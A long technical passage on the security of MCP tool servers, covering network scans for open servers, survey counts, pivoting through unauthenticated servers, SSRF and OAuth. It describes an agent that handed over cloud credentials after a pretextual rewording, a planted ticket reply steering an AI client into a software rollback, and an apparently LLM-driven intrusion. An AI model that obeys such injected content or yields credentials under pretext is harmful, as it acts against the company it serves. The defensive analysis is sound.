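Browser makers have begun to restrict these requests. WICG's *Local Network Access*, a draft standard, sorts addresses into public, local and loopback. A page from a public address needs the user's permission before it can contact a local or loopback one. The browser checks the actual address of each new connection, so a hostname that moves from a public address to 127.0.0.1 triggers the permission prompt. The draft counts 0.0.0.0 as loopback, so the route Lumelsky used also requires permission.

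Adoption is recent and uneven:

| Browser | State of the restriction |
|---|---|
| Chrome | Launch planned for version 141, then moved to 142 |
| Edge | On by default from version 143 |
| Firefox | On by default for desktop users from version 153 |
| Safari | Its engine, WebKit, had no permission prompt in July 2026 |

Thompson (2025) announced Chrome's change in *Intent to Ship*, Microsoft documents Edge's, and CyberInsider reported Firefox's new default. The evidence for WebKit is a development entry, *Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub* (Gower, 2026). The change it describes treats any request that would need a prompt as denied until a prompt exists.

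The first versions of the prompt did not cover every kind of connection. Firefox 154 extended it to WebSockets, which keep a two-way channel open between a page and a server (Linuxiac, *Firefox 154 Adds WebSocket Local Network Protection and New AI Controls*). Chromestatus's *Intent to Ship* (2026) announced the same change for Chrome. Chrome for Developers (September 2026) described a fix for Background Fetch, a download feature that sites could use to avoid the checks.

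The permission has some gaps that matter particularly on company networks. Chrome's launch version did not check navigation of the main window, so a page could still send the window to a local address. According to the draft, Chromium, the code base of Chrome and Edge, enforces the permission only for public pages. An intruder who controls the meeting-room screen could therefore serve a page from it that tries the localhost ports on the laptop of any employee who opens it. Chromium also treats a page fetched through a proxy as coming from the proxy's address. If a company sends its web traffic through a proxy with a local address, every public page counts as local and may contact other local addresses without a prompt.

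The prompt also relies on the user's judgement. MDN's *Local network access* lists separate permissions for local and loopback addresses, so a user can let a site reach a printer without letting it reach ports on their own machine. Van Ieperen found that prompts are effective against DNS rebinding, but warned after crawling 45,000 websites that users may get used to accepting them. Many of the sites contacted local addresses, mostly because of bot-detection scripts, developers' mistakes or attempts to reach an installed program. The WICG draft says that local services should not rely on the browser to protect them.

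### Callers that are not browsers

The `Host` and `Origin` checks work because browsers set these headers themselves and don't let a page change them. Any other program can set them to any value. The script on the meeting-room screen, which can leave out `Origin`, can also send `Host: orders.internal:8000`, as client machine 1 does. On a shared build machine, another user's program can send `Host: localhost:8000`. In both cases the request passes every check in this section, and the server runs the tool.

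A server that passes a test for DNS rebinding may still accept calls from any program that can reach its port. To refuse them, it has to require something the program can't make up, such as an access token.

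## Finding tool servers and measuring how many require credentials

The simplest way to learn whether a tool server requires a credential is to send it a request without one. Security companies and university researchers have done this to thousands of servers on the public internet, and an administrator can do it to every machine on a company network segment. Others look for tool servers uninvited. A SANS Internet Storm Center diary describes 14 days of logs from a small web host that ran no AI software. Along with the usual probes for passwords and WordPress flaws, the logs recorded a systematic search for MCP servers.

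### From an open port to a list of tools

MCP has no port number of its own, so an open port 8000 could belong to a tool server, a test website or a printer's control page. A scan narrows this down in three steps:

1. Find ports that might belong to an MCP server.
2. Send each one a protocol message and check that the reply is valid MCP.
3. Request the list of tools.

To find servers, the internet studies mostly use search engines such as Shodan and FOFA, which connect to public addresses and store the replies. Knostic, a security company, wrote more than 100 Shodan filters for signs of MCP, such as the text `"jsonrpc": "2.0"` or a link to the path `/mcp`. GuidePoint Security's *When MCP Deployment Security Makes You Say AI, AI, AI* describes a simpler method. A plain GET request to one of the company's own servers returned an error with two headers, `server: uvicorn` (a Python web server)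 and `mcp-session-id`, and a search based on these headers found just over 8,400 hosts.

Most candidates turn out not to be tool servers, so Knostic's script sent each one an `initialize` message. It accepted only replies that used JSON-RPC 2.0, repeated the request's `id`, contained a result instead of an error, and described the server. If the root path failed, the script tried `/mcp`, `/api/mcp`, `/sse` and others, because developers choose the path themselves.

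That script would now overlook some servers. Under Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026), a server that supports only the July 2026 revision rejects `initialize` with the HTTP error 400. It has no session ID to send either, so it lacks one of GuidePoint's two headers. A current scanner should start with `server/discover`, which every server must support under the new revision. Sent to the orders server, the request looks like this:

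```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: orders.internal:8000
Mcp-Method: server/discover
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": "scan-1",
  "method": "server/discover",
  "params": {
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
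    }
  }
}
```

The reply determines what the scanner does next:

| Reply | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A result that lists `supportedVersions` | MCP server, current protocol | Send `tools/list` |
| Error 400 with the MCP code -32022 | MCP server, different version | Retry with a version from the error message |
| Another error, without a code from the new revision | Older MCP server, or no MCP server at all | Send `initialize` |
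| Error 401 or 403 | A service that refuses the request, perhaps an MCP server | Record the port and ask its owner |

A successful reply usually contains the server's name and version as well. Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) warns that this information is self-reported, so a decoy or an impostor can use any name.

The third step, `tools/list`, doesn't run any tools; only `tools/call` does. Knostic stopped at the list because a call could change a stranger's data or run up a bill. Censys, a company that scans the public internet and sells the data, also stopped there in *MCP Servers on the Internet*. Censys points out that a tool named `shell_exec` may not work, or may need a personal token before it does anything. A server can also give its tool list to anyone but refuse to run the tools. These studies usually describe a server as open if it lists its tools without a credential,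 which is good evidence, but not proof, that it would also run them without one.

### Counts on the public internet

In July 2025, Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reported Knostic's total of 1,862 servers. In December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the risk-rating company Bitsight had found roughly 1,000 servers without authorization. TrendAI's *MCP Security*, from the security company Trend Micro, counted only 492, but it looked for servers with neither client authentication nor encryption, which excluded open servers behind HTTPS. Those 492 servers offered 1,402 tools, and about 74% of the servers ran on large cloud platforms.

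Most of the 2026 studies counted more servers than these. They include two academic-style papers, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026).

| Study | Date | Servers counted | What a server had to do to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | July 2025 | 1,862 | Match Shodan filters and answer a handshake |
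| Censys | 28 April 2026 | 12,520 | Answer Censys's own MCP probe |
| Zhou and colleagues | May 2026 | 7,973 | Return a valid MCP reply to `initialize` |
| GuidePoint Security | June 2026 | 2,045 | Match the header search and complete a handshake |
| Padilla | July 2026 | 640 | Answer `initialize` with its version and capabilities |

The studies in the table searched different places, so the rise and fall in their counts over three months doesn't show that MCP grew and then collapsed. Padilla gathered web addresses from eleven sources, including certificate records, software registries and MCP directories, and tried at most 4,110 candidates in a run. GuidePoint chose to look only for servers launched with one Python tool, `uvx`. Censys sent its own probe and kept adding servers after its first count. It began collecting on 24 April, had found 12,520 services by 28 April and passed 21,000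 by 6 May. Most of that rise probably came from the scan reaching more addresses, since so many new servers are unlikely to have started in eight days.

The studies also count servers differently. Censys's 12,520 services shared 8,758 IP addresses, and one address hosted 177 of them. Of the total, 42.6% had exactly the same set of tool names as at least one other service. GuidePoint found 2,305 open servers, then removed duplicates from address ranges where every address returns the same response. Before that step, a server called `news-extractor` had appeared 260 times, almost always on one company's network. Censys listed 262 services with that name and kept them in its total.

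A scan that connects to bare IP addresses misses servers that need a hostname. In Censys's data, 4,823 services (38.5%) answered only if the connection named the right host. The protocol version a probe requests can also affect the results. Censys reported that 89.4% of services used version 2025-03-26, which it took for the latest, although two newer versions were already out. In the old handshake, a server replies with the version the client requested if the server supports it, so the figure may reflect what Censys's probe requested more than which versions the servers support.

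Some of the servers are honeypots, decoys set up to record attacks. Censys found one server, named `prod-corp-mcp-server`, that advertised production database settings and what looked like API keys on 18 hosts. None of the data seemed genuine, and Censys concluded that the server was most likely a honeypot. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports attacks that the security company Wiz captured with honeypots.

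Some tool servers stop responding within days. Padilla ran the same search four times between 15 and 24 July and confirmed 72, 140, 464 and 296 servers, or 640 different ones in all. The first run was a calibration pass with fewer sources, which explains part of the early increase. Of the 464 servers in the third run, 193 (41.6%) did not answer three days later. Padilla attributes this to preview deployments, automated tests and laptops that go offline, so some of the missing servers may well have come back.

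Directories can list servers that no longer exist. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) describes 15,465 MCP servers that OX Security found in public marketplaces. Some entries pointed to expired domains and others to consumer tunnels. The figure counts listings, so it can't be compared with a count of servers that responded.

### How many require a credential

A study can estimate the share of servers that require credentials only if it can find those servers. Censys's probe could list tools only on servers that required no login, so its total can't be used to estimate that share. Goldberg reports that all 119 servers Knostic checked by hand listed their tools without authentication. If these were a random sample of the 1,862 servers, the share of protected servers among the 1,862 would be below about 2.5%, with 95% confidence. But all 1,862 had already answered a handshake without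 credentials, so they exclude servers that reject connections without credentials at the first message.

Zhou and colleagues come closest to a usable share. They collected 28,715 candidates from FOFA and Shodan, sent each an `initialize` message and kept the 7,973 that returned a valid reply. Their script also recorded how each server handled authentication:

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
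| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

Two researchers reviewed a random sample of 100 servers from the final set and found one that was not an MCP server. This review could not show which MCP servers the set left out. A server that refuses an `initialize` request without sending a JSON-RPC message would have failed the test even though it requires credentials, so the true share of open servers may be lower than 40.55%. Most of the open servers that the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations and did not appear to hold sensitive data, though one exposed a real customer database.

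"No OAuth" covers much more than "no authentication". In the table above, 69.55% of servers lack OAuth, but 29 percentage points of that are servers that ask for a static token or key. A static key has weaknesses, but it does keep out a neighbour who doesn't have it. (OAuth is no guarantee either: Zhou and colleagues found at least one flaw in every OAuth server they tested.)

Padilla's headline figure is that 380 of 414 servers tested (91.8%) lacked OAuth. This is easy to misread as the share that required no credentials, and the paper at one point calls it the rate of "unauthenticated servers", but its table lists the two separately. In the third run, 106 of 464 confirmed servers (about 23%) exposed tools to direct calls without any credential. Padilla gives no such count for the other runs.

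The selection of servers also raised the 91.8% figure. To be confirmed, a server had to answer `initialize` without credentials, and Padilla then dropped confirmed servers that rejected the test program's probes. An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Out of 100 servers, 40 are open, 30 use static keys and 30 use OAuth, so the true share without OAuth is 70%. If 24 of the OAuth servers refuse the first request and are excluded, 70 of the remaining 76 lack OAuth, and the measured share is 92%. Padilla acknowledges that the untested servers may differ from the tested ones and that the size of the bias is unknown.

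The more recent *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that 53% of 8,774 remote servers had no authentication, based on telemetry from AllMCPs. This figure and the result of Zhou and colleagues suggest that roughly half of public servers that answer a scan have no authentication, though well-protected servers are the hardest to count.

Censys and Padilla both report the number 687, but they counted different things, and the match appears to be a coincidence. Censys counted services whose tool names suggest control over a system, such as running commands or managing processes. It found about 90 services with a tool named `run_command`, `execute_command` or something similar. Padilla counted individual tools, across the 640 confirmed servers, whose names or descriptions suggest that they run shell commands. One server can offer several such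 tools. Neither number is a count of tools that someone ran successfully.

### Private networks

All of these studies cover the public internet, and none measures tool servers inside private networks. Goldberg mentions that many more servers may be running there, and Zhou and colleagues explicitly excluded attackers who can reach a company's internal network.

The public figures are a poor substitute for scanning the internal network. People who install a server behind a company firewall may see less need for a login, which would make open servers more common inside than outside. But a public sample contains many demonstrations that their owners left open on purpose, and a company may require its staff login for every internal service, which would make open servers less common inside. These studies don't show which effect is larger, so the company with 40 machines can find out only by scanning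 its segment.

### An inventory of one segment

The US National Security Agency recommends exactly that. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from May 2026, advises organisations to keep an inventory of all MCP agents and tools, with their versions, patch history and known flaws, and to scan local networks regularly. The scans should look for

- servers that anyone can use without logging in,
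- servers with known flaws or outdated software,
- servers that someone installed without approval, and
- servers with open traffic to or from the internet.

The NSA also advises comparing each scan with the one before, because MCP servers may change ports.

The company could start by scanning from a laptop plugged into the segment. Trying every port on 40 machines takes 40 × 65,535 = 2,621,400 connection attempts, or about 44 minutes at 1,000 a second. Checking only port 8000 and a few others would be faster, but could miss servers like those earlier in this account, which used ports 3002 and 3080. On each open port, the scanner sends `server/discover` and then, if necessary, `initialize`, to each of the usual paths. If it finds a server, it requests the tool list without a credential. It must never send `tools/call` to an unfamiliar server, since a careless call to the releases server,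 for example, could start a software release.

Two scans a week apart might produce these differences:

| Address and port | First scan | Second scan | What the administrator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192.168.1.20:8000 | Orders server lists its tools | Refuses without a credential | Checks that client machines 1 and 2 can still use it |
| 192.168.1.22:8000 | Tickets server lists its tools | Closed | Looks for the server elsewhere |
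| 192.168.1.22:8001 | Closed | Tickets server lists its tools | Corrects the inventory and adds authentication |
| 192.168.1.37:3002 | Closed | Unknown server lists 112 tools | Finds out who started it and why |

The first scan alone would have missed the unknown server, and the second alone would not have shown that the tickets server had moved.

The NSA names several programs for this work, including MCP Scanner, Ramparts, CyberMCP and Proximity. Before relying on one, an administrator should check whether it searches a range of addresses or only examines servers it has been given. Its risk ratings should also be treated with some caution. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) quotes a July 2026 study in which existing scanners rated 96.89% of MCP servers as risky and the researchers judged those signals unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63%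 of servers in its lowest risk band. Testing whether a server lists its tools to a caller without a credential gives a much firmer result than either score.

A network scan finds only what the scanning machine can reach at that moment. It misses laptops that are closed, and a firewall may block the scanning machine from a server that other machines can reach. The company should therefore repeat the scan at different times of day, from each network segment and from the VPN. It should scan by hostname as well as IP address, because a server that checks the `Host` header may reject a request for `192.168.1.20:8000` but accept one for `orders.internal:8000`.

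A network scan doesn't find servers that run over stdio or listen only on 127.0.0.1, or servers on a container network whose ports the host doesn't publish. To find these, an administrator has to look on the machines themselves. On Linux, `ss -ltnp`, run as root, lists the listening ports and the programs that opened them, but it also has to be run inside each container. The configuration files of AI clients show which stdio servers they start. The process list on a developer's machine may reveal a tunnel.

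An MCP scan can miss a reachable port. The web interface that exposed the documentation server in CVE-2026-54504 did not use MCP messages, so `server/discover` and `initialize` would both have failed there.

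## How an unauthenticated tool server extends a break-in

Suppose an intruder takes over the meeting-room screen in the company with 40 machines, perhaps through an old flaw in its software. The screen stores no business data and has no account on any other system. If the orders server listens on the segment and requires no credential, the intruder can still reach the orders database:

1. The intruder finds the server by probing the segment for open ports and MCP replies, as an administrator does for an inventory. On a machine that runs an AI client, the client's configuration already contains the address.
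2. The intruder requests the tool list, and the server returns each tool's name, description and inputs.
3. The intruder picks a tool and calls it.
4. The server connects to the database with its own stored password, and the database carries out the request.
5. The server returns the result, which may include an address or password for yet another system.

Security specialists call the tool server in this sequence a pivot, a system that an intruder uses to reach others they couldn't reach before. Any internal web service that stores a password and requires no login could be a pivot. MCP mainly shortens steps 2 and 3. An intruder who finds a home-made service may have to work out its paths and inputs by trial and error, but an MCP server supplies them on request. The security company Wiz points out that one generic client can also call every MCP server.

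Most internet surveys stopped at step 2, but Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* went on to step 3. About 70% of the exposed servers returned their full tool list to an anonymous caller, about 42% returned real data when the researchers called a tool, and about 10% gave access to a sensitive back end. So roughly three in five of the servers that listed their tools also returned data. Wiz doesn't report how many servers these percentages are based on, and all the servers were on the public internet.

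### Stored credentials and the confused deputy

The meeting-room screen would need a password to access the orders database, and the database may be on a network the screen can't reach. The tool server has both the password and a route to the database.

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone else. An unauthenticated tool server hardly needs to be tricked, because it has no rule about who may call it. In this case, the tool server and the database both work as their developers intended. The database can't check the original caller because the request it receives contains nothing about that caller.

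Model Context Protocol's security guidance uses the term "confused deputy" more narrowly, for an attack on servers that do use OAuth. The attack targets a server that connects many AI clients to one outside service using a single fixed client ID. After a user approves that ID once, the service leaves a cookie in the user's browser and may skip the approval page next time. An attacker can then register a new client with the server, give a return address the attacker controls, and send the user a link. If the user clicks it and the service skips the approval page, the attacker receives a code to exchange for an access token. The guidance therefore requires the server to get the user's consent separately for each client. An intruder on a network segment with open servers doesn't need this attack, because those servers accept requests without a token.

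How much the intruder gains depends on the stored credential. TrendAI notes that a tool server typically has broad access because its one credential must cover everything any user might need. Every caller then gets the same access. Credentials written into a configuration file also tend to stay valid for a long time because they are awkward to replace. At least 8 of the 492 open servers TrendAI found had tools to list, create, change and delete cloud resources.

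### One compromised machine out of 40

The network allows connections between 156 client-server pairs in the company's segment, but only 6 are intended. One way to measure what this means for a break-in is to count the back ends an intruder can use from each machine. This count assumes that each back end accepts connections only from the machine that runs its tool server, and that all four tool servers are open to the segment.

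| Machine the intruder controls | Number of machines | Back ends within reach if only the 6 intended pairs work | Back ends within reach now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs neither a client nor a tool server | 33 | 0 | 4 |
| Runs an AI client | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Runs a tool server | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Total over all 40 machines | 40 | 10 | 160 |

The total of 160 is the 156 network pairs plus the 4 cases in which the intruder is already on the tool server's machine. If every machine is equally likely to be compromised first, the intruder reaches an average of 160 / 40 = 4 back ends, compared with 10 / 40 = 0.25 if the network allowed only the intended pairs. The change is greatest for the 33 ordinary machines. The company has probably given little thought to protecting a printer or a forgotten test machine, because neither was supposed to have access to anything.

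An intruder who reaches a back end through the tools alone can do only what the tools allow, such as changing orders or answering customers in the company's name. The releases server may allow the most harm. The intruder could use it to roll the company's software back to a version with a known security flaw, then exploit that flaw to attack systems far outside the office segment.

### Data that the tools return

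In the best-documented exposure of real data, CVE-2025-61510, Zhou and colleagues found a customer database behind an open server. The company had meant the server for internal use but had mistakenly left out authentication, so anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records with names, e-mail addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The researchers reported the problem to the company, and they do not describe any theft.

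Exposing the server to the internet and not requiring a login were separate mistakes. If the company had moved the server behind its firewall but still required no login, every machine that could connect from inside could still have queried the records.

Wiz describes a wider range of cases but does not name the servers' owners. One server returned a named person's retirement-account balance. Another gave access to an issue tracker that contained security cases and passwords or keys written into them. On a business-intelligence platform, an anonymous caller could list every connected database and run any query. The researchers called many of these tools and received the data, which is firmer evidence than a list of tool names.

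Some replies contained credentials. In one case, the logs of a cloud function included API keys. In another, a tool returned the connection details for a database, including the login.

A tool may also return more than its description suggests. Padilla tested `lectorium-corpus-mcp`, a server for searching a collection of documents. The server inserted the caller's search text into a database command without checking it, and a test input that altered the command produced a much larger reply than an ordinary search. Padilla did not read the documents, and the maintainer has since released a patch. A similar mistake in the orders server could let a caller copy every order through a tool meant to look up one.

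### Commands on the server

Some tools are designed to run commands or code on the server's machine. Others do so by accident, when they pass a caller's input to a command interpreter without making it safe. In both cases, the intruder gets roughly the rights of the server process, including access to its files, its network connections and usually the stored credential.

An intruder who steals the tool server's credential can do more damage than one who can only call its tools. The orders tools can look up and change orders, but the database password they use may also permit deleting the whole table. As with the GitLab token described earlier, the intruder can keep a copy of the password and use it after the company has shut down the tool server.

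Padilla flagged 38 of 414 audited servers for accidental command execution. The tests sent only harmless input and treated indirect signs, such as delays and revealing error messages, as evidence. Padilla has not yet measured how often the tests are wrong, so the figure is an estimate. Wiz found that servers that execute code or forward requests were the least common problem but arguably the most severe.

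Wiz also found servers that offer a language-model agent as a tool. The agent has shell access to the back end and carries out requests written in ordinary language. One agent refused when the researchers asked to see its cloud credentials, but returned them when the researchers described the same action as a routine check of the machine's cloud role. This is a confused deputy in the full sense, because the agent's training or instructions set a limit and a false explanation led the agent to exceed it. If the server had required a credential from the caller, the request would not have reached the agent.

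### Requests to internal addresses

Many tool servers can fetch a web page for the model. The caller supplies the address, and the server sends the request from its own position in the network. If the server doesn't restrict which addresses it accepts, the caller can make it request an internal one, an attack called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

The intruder can already use the meeting-room screen to try to connect to the 39 other machines on the segment. Request forgery also lets the intruder send requests to addresses that only the tool server can reach, such as systems on a second network or a program on the server's own machine that listens only on 127.0.0.1.

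When a tool server runs in the cloud, an attacker's most valuable target is often the metadata service. Large cloud providers run it at 169.254.169.254, where programs on a cloud machine can get information about that machine and often temporary credentials for the company's cloud account. Machines elsewhere can't connect to it, but a tool server that fetches any address it is given can connect on their behalf.

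Wiz provides the firmest evidence that this works. Its researchers reached the metadata service through a tool and received temporary credentials on a small number of hosts, which the company does not specify.

Padilla's evidence covers more servers but is less direct. The tests flagged 29 of 414 servers (7.0%) for request forgery. The published example is `epwforge`, a document-processing server with a tool called `fetch_url` that accepted any address. A request for the metadata address took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 for a baseline request. Padilla retrieved no content but took the delay as confirmation that the server could reach the metadata service and that cloud credentials were therefore accessible.

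The delay suggests only that the server tried to connect instead of rejecting the address, which is already a flaw. A metadata service normally answers within milliseconds, so a wait of nearly 12 seconds could mean that the connection timed out. Even a server that can reach the service may not get credentials from it. Amazon's cloud, for example, lets operators require a session token first, and a tool that only fetches pages can't request one. The developer fixed `epwforge` by limiting the tool to a list of approved sites.

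Request forgery can also work in the other direction, from a tool server to its clients. According to the Model Context Protocol's guidance, a client preparing to log in through OAuth fetches several addresses that the server supplies. An intruder who controls the server can supply internal addresses, which makes the client send requests to them from its own machine. The guidance recommends that clients refuse private addresses at this step. The attack matters most for clients that run on their own servers, because they may have access to systems that the tool server can't reach.

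### False results for AI clients

An intruder who can change a tool server's results can also influence employees' AI applications, because each result affects what the model does next. The model may then make a harmful tool call for the intruder, using an employee's access.

Suppose the example company's releases server requires a credential but its tickets server doesn't. The intruder can't call the releases server from the meeting-room screen, but can add a reply to a support request saying that the known remedy is to restore last year's release. When the employee at client machine 3 asks the AI application to deal with the request, the model reads the reply and may call the releases server to roll the software back. The releases server receives a valid credential from a client that is meant to use it. The employee can stop the call at the permission prompt, but the rollback may look like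 a sensible answer to the ticket.

A server that any machine can write to may affect every other server that the same AI client uses, so the company can't treat the tickets server as unimportant just because its data is dull.

An intruder can also feed false results to a client in other ways. One who can run commands on a tool server can change the server program. One who can intercept unencrypted traffic can alter a reply before it reaches the client, a risk that TrendAI considers more prevalent in companies' own networks than in the cloud. An intruder might also set up a fake server in place of the real one.

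There is less evidence for this kind of attack than for the other three. TrendAI describes altering traffic as a risk but reports no case of it. Wiz found many exposed servers with tools for creating, changing and deleting records, including customer records and access rights, but did not call the tools because doing so might have caused damage. Some of them may have rejected anonymous calls.

### Confirmed intrusions

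Nearly all of this evidence comes from researchers' tests of servers. No public incident report appears to describe an intruder moving through an unauthenticated MCP server inside a private network, but two real intrusions resemble parts of the sequence.

In the first case, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. The attackers posed as an employer and persuaded an engineer to download a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, they used the engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of systems that two wallet developers used. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers from the exchange's wallets.

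This confirms that intruders have used a company's internal AI tool to get from one machine to others. The published accounts do not describe the tool as an MCP server or suggest that it lacked authentication. The attackers may well have used it with the engineer's own login, in which case a password or token would not have stopped them. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published on 30 October, mentioned a compromised laptop and a service container but no AI tool. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that this was the first large incident whose public record raises the question of what attackers can do with a victim's AI tools, and that none of the other steps required AI.

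The second intrusion began with a notebook, which is not an MCP server. Marimo is a program in which people write and run Python code in a web browser. A flaw in its terminal, CVE-2026-39987, let anyone who could connect run commands on the machine. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, describes how an intruder used it on 10 May 2026, as observed by the security company Sysdig:

| Time since first connection | What the intruder did |
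|---|---|
| 0 min 0 s | Connected to the notebook's terminal |
| 0 min 30 s | Began searching the machine for stored credentials |
| 62 min 47 s | Used a stolen cloud key for the first time |
| 63 min 8 s | Requested a login key from the cloud account's store of secrets |
| 66 min 46 s | Logged in to a bastion, a machine that serves as the entrance to an internal network |
| 68 min 39 s | Sent the last command for copying an internal database |

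Clark says the whole chain took under an hour, but the report's timestamps add up to almost 69 minutes. The intruder was not visibly active for most of that time, and the work on the bastion took less than two minutes.

Like a tool server, the notebook's machine stored credentials for other systems. It was open to the internet and held keys to systems that were not, and the intruder used those keys to move from one system to the next. The intruder had to copy the keys and use them from elsewhere, which left traces. For example, the cloud account received 12 requests for secrets from 11 different addresses within 22 seconds. A caller of an open tool server doesn't need to copy the credential, because the server can use it on the caller's behalf. Clark does not identify the owner of the systems, which may have been decoys.

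Clark also concludes that a language-model agent chose the commands as the intrusion progressed. The evidence is circumstantial but fairly convincing. The commands separated their output with markers that would help a program read it, and a stray comment in Chinese said, in effect, "see what else we can do". The agent also guessed a database table's name from little more than the type of application it seemed to expect. An MCP server would be easy for such an agent to use, because developers write tool descriptions for language models to read.

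Security advisories are weaker evidence of intrusions because they describe what an attacker could do. CraftedSignal's *Unauthenticated Remote Access and Credential Exposure in Telnyx MCP Server* (2026) covers CVE-2026-81098, a flaw with a severity score of 9.1 out of 10. The server, from the communications company Telnyx, listened on every interface without authentication, so a remote caller could run its tools and obtain its API credentials. The US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used includes the Marimo flaw but, according to CraftedSignal, not this one.

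The lack of confirmed cases is weak reassurance, because this misuse is hard to notice. Wiz explains that the back end receives an ordinary request with the usual credential, so there is no failed login to trigger an alarm. TrendAI adds that the intruder's actions appear in the logs under the tool server's account. An investigator who looks only at the orders database can't tell the intruder's queries from an employee's.

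The tool server's own log can be more useful, if it records where each call came from. A call from an unfamiliar address may be normal on the public internet, but on a segment where only client machines 1 and 2 should use the orders server, a single call from the meeting-room screen is a clear sign of trouble.

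## Access tokens and what they prove to a tool server

The meeting-room screen can call the orders server because the server requires no credential. The simplest remedy is a static key, a long random string that the operator stores in the settings of the server and of each client that may use it. The client sends the key with every request:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: orders.internal:8000
Authorization: Bearer 4vQ9...
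Mcp-Method: tools/call
```

The server needs only a few lines of code to check it. MCP Sentry's *MCP07 — Authentication / Transport*, a rule for scanning server code, gives this example:

```js
if (req.headers.authorization !== `Bearer ${process.env.MCP_TOKEN}`) {
    return res.status(401).end();
}
```

In these lines, JavaScript substitutes the word `undefined` if the operator forgets to set `MCP_TOKEN`, so the server accepts `Bearer undefined` from anyone. It is safer for the server to refuse to start if `MCP_TOKEN` is not set.

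A correct key proves only that the caller has the key. If client machines 1 and 2 share one, the operator can't tell from the orders server's log which of them made a call. If an intruder takes over machine 2, the operator has to replace the key, and machine 1 loses access to the server until someone updates its key too. The company can avoid both problems by issuing a separate key for each of its six client-server pairs.

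Separate keys don't help much against copying. A proxy that records request headers stores the key in its log, a developer may commit a configuration file containing the key to a shared code repository, and anyone who can intercept traffic on an unencrypted connection can read the key. Each copy works until the operator changes the key, which may not happen for years. Still, requiring a static key would block the meeting-room screen, and it may be enough for a handful of servers with one operator.

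### Finding the authorization server

With OAuth, a separate authorization server gives the client a temporary credential, called an access token, after the user logs in. The tool server checks this token but never receives the user's password.

Suppose the orders server now has a TLS certificate and relies on an authorization server at `https://login.example.com`. The employee at client machine 1 asks about order 5512. The client has no token yet, so it sends its call without one, and the orders server refuses:

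```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://orders.internal:8000/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
  scope="orders:read"
```

The refusal contains the address of a short description of the server, the protected resource metadata, which the client downloads next:

```json
{
  "resource": "https://orders.internal:8000/mcp",
  "authorization_servers": ["https://login.example.com"],
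  "scopes_supported": ["orders:read"]
}
```

If the refusal doesn't include the address, the client tries two standard locations on the same server. It then fetches a second description, this time from the authorization server, with the addresses for logging in and collecting tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the `issuer` in this second description to match, character for character, the address the client used to find it. A file on `attacker.example` that names `honest.example` as its issuer fails this test.

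In *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, Dissanayaka (2026) follows the same steps for a desktop assistant fetching a document from a company file store, and stresses that the assistant never has to guess where to ask for permission. But the client relies on the tool server for that information. A hostile tool server can name a hostile authorization server, which matters once the user has logged in.

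### Registering the client

The authorization server needs to know which application is asking for access and where to send the result. Having an administrator enter these details in advance is practical for the company's three client machines, but Model Context Protocol points out that clients can't all register with every authorization server.

Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) gives clients an order of preference:

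1. Use details that an administrator has registered in advance.
2. Use a Client ID Metadata Document, if the authorization server supports it.
3. Use Dynamic Client Registration, in which the client sends its details to the authorization server and receives an ID.
4. Ask the user to enter the details.

With a Client ID Metadata Document, the client's ID is a web address, such as `https://app.example.com/oauth/client-metadata.json`. The application's developer publishes a file there with the application's name and the callback addresses to which the authorization server may return the user's browser. The authorization server downloads the file and checks that the client ID in it matches the file's address and that the file lists the requested callback address.

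The file is public, so another program on the employee's machine can use the same ID and wait for the result on the same localhost port. The ID therefore doesn't prove which program is making the request. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that the documents alone can't prevent such impersonation, and requires the authorization server to show the user the hostname of the callback address. An authorization server that downloads files from addresses supplied by strangers must also guard against request forgery.

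### Consent and PKCE

The client now opens the employee's browser at the authorization server's login page. The address contains the details of the request, here without the usual encoding:

```text
https://login.example.com/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=https://app.example.com/oauth/client-metadata.json
  &redirect_uri=http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback
  &scope=orders:read
  &state=k7Qz...
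  &resource=https://orders.internal:8000/mcp
  &code_challenge=E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM
  &code_challenge_method=S256
```

The employee logs in and allows the application to read orders. The authorization server then redirects the browser to the callback address with an authorization code, a short-lived string that the client exchanges for the token. The client checks that `state`, a random value it chose, has come back unchanged, so that an attacker can't substitute the response to a different request.

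The code passes through the browser, where another program might intercept it. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) makes an intercepted code useless:

1. Before opening the browser, the client creates a random secret, the verifier.
2. It applies the one-way function SHA-256 and sends only the result, the challenge: `challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier))`.
3. The authorization server stores the challenge with the code.
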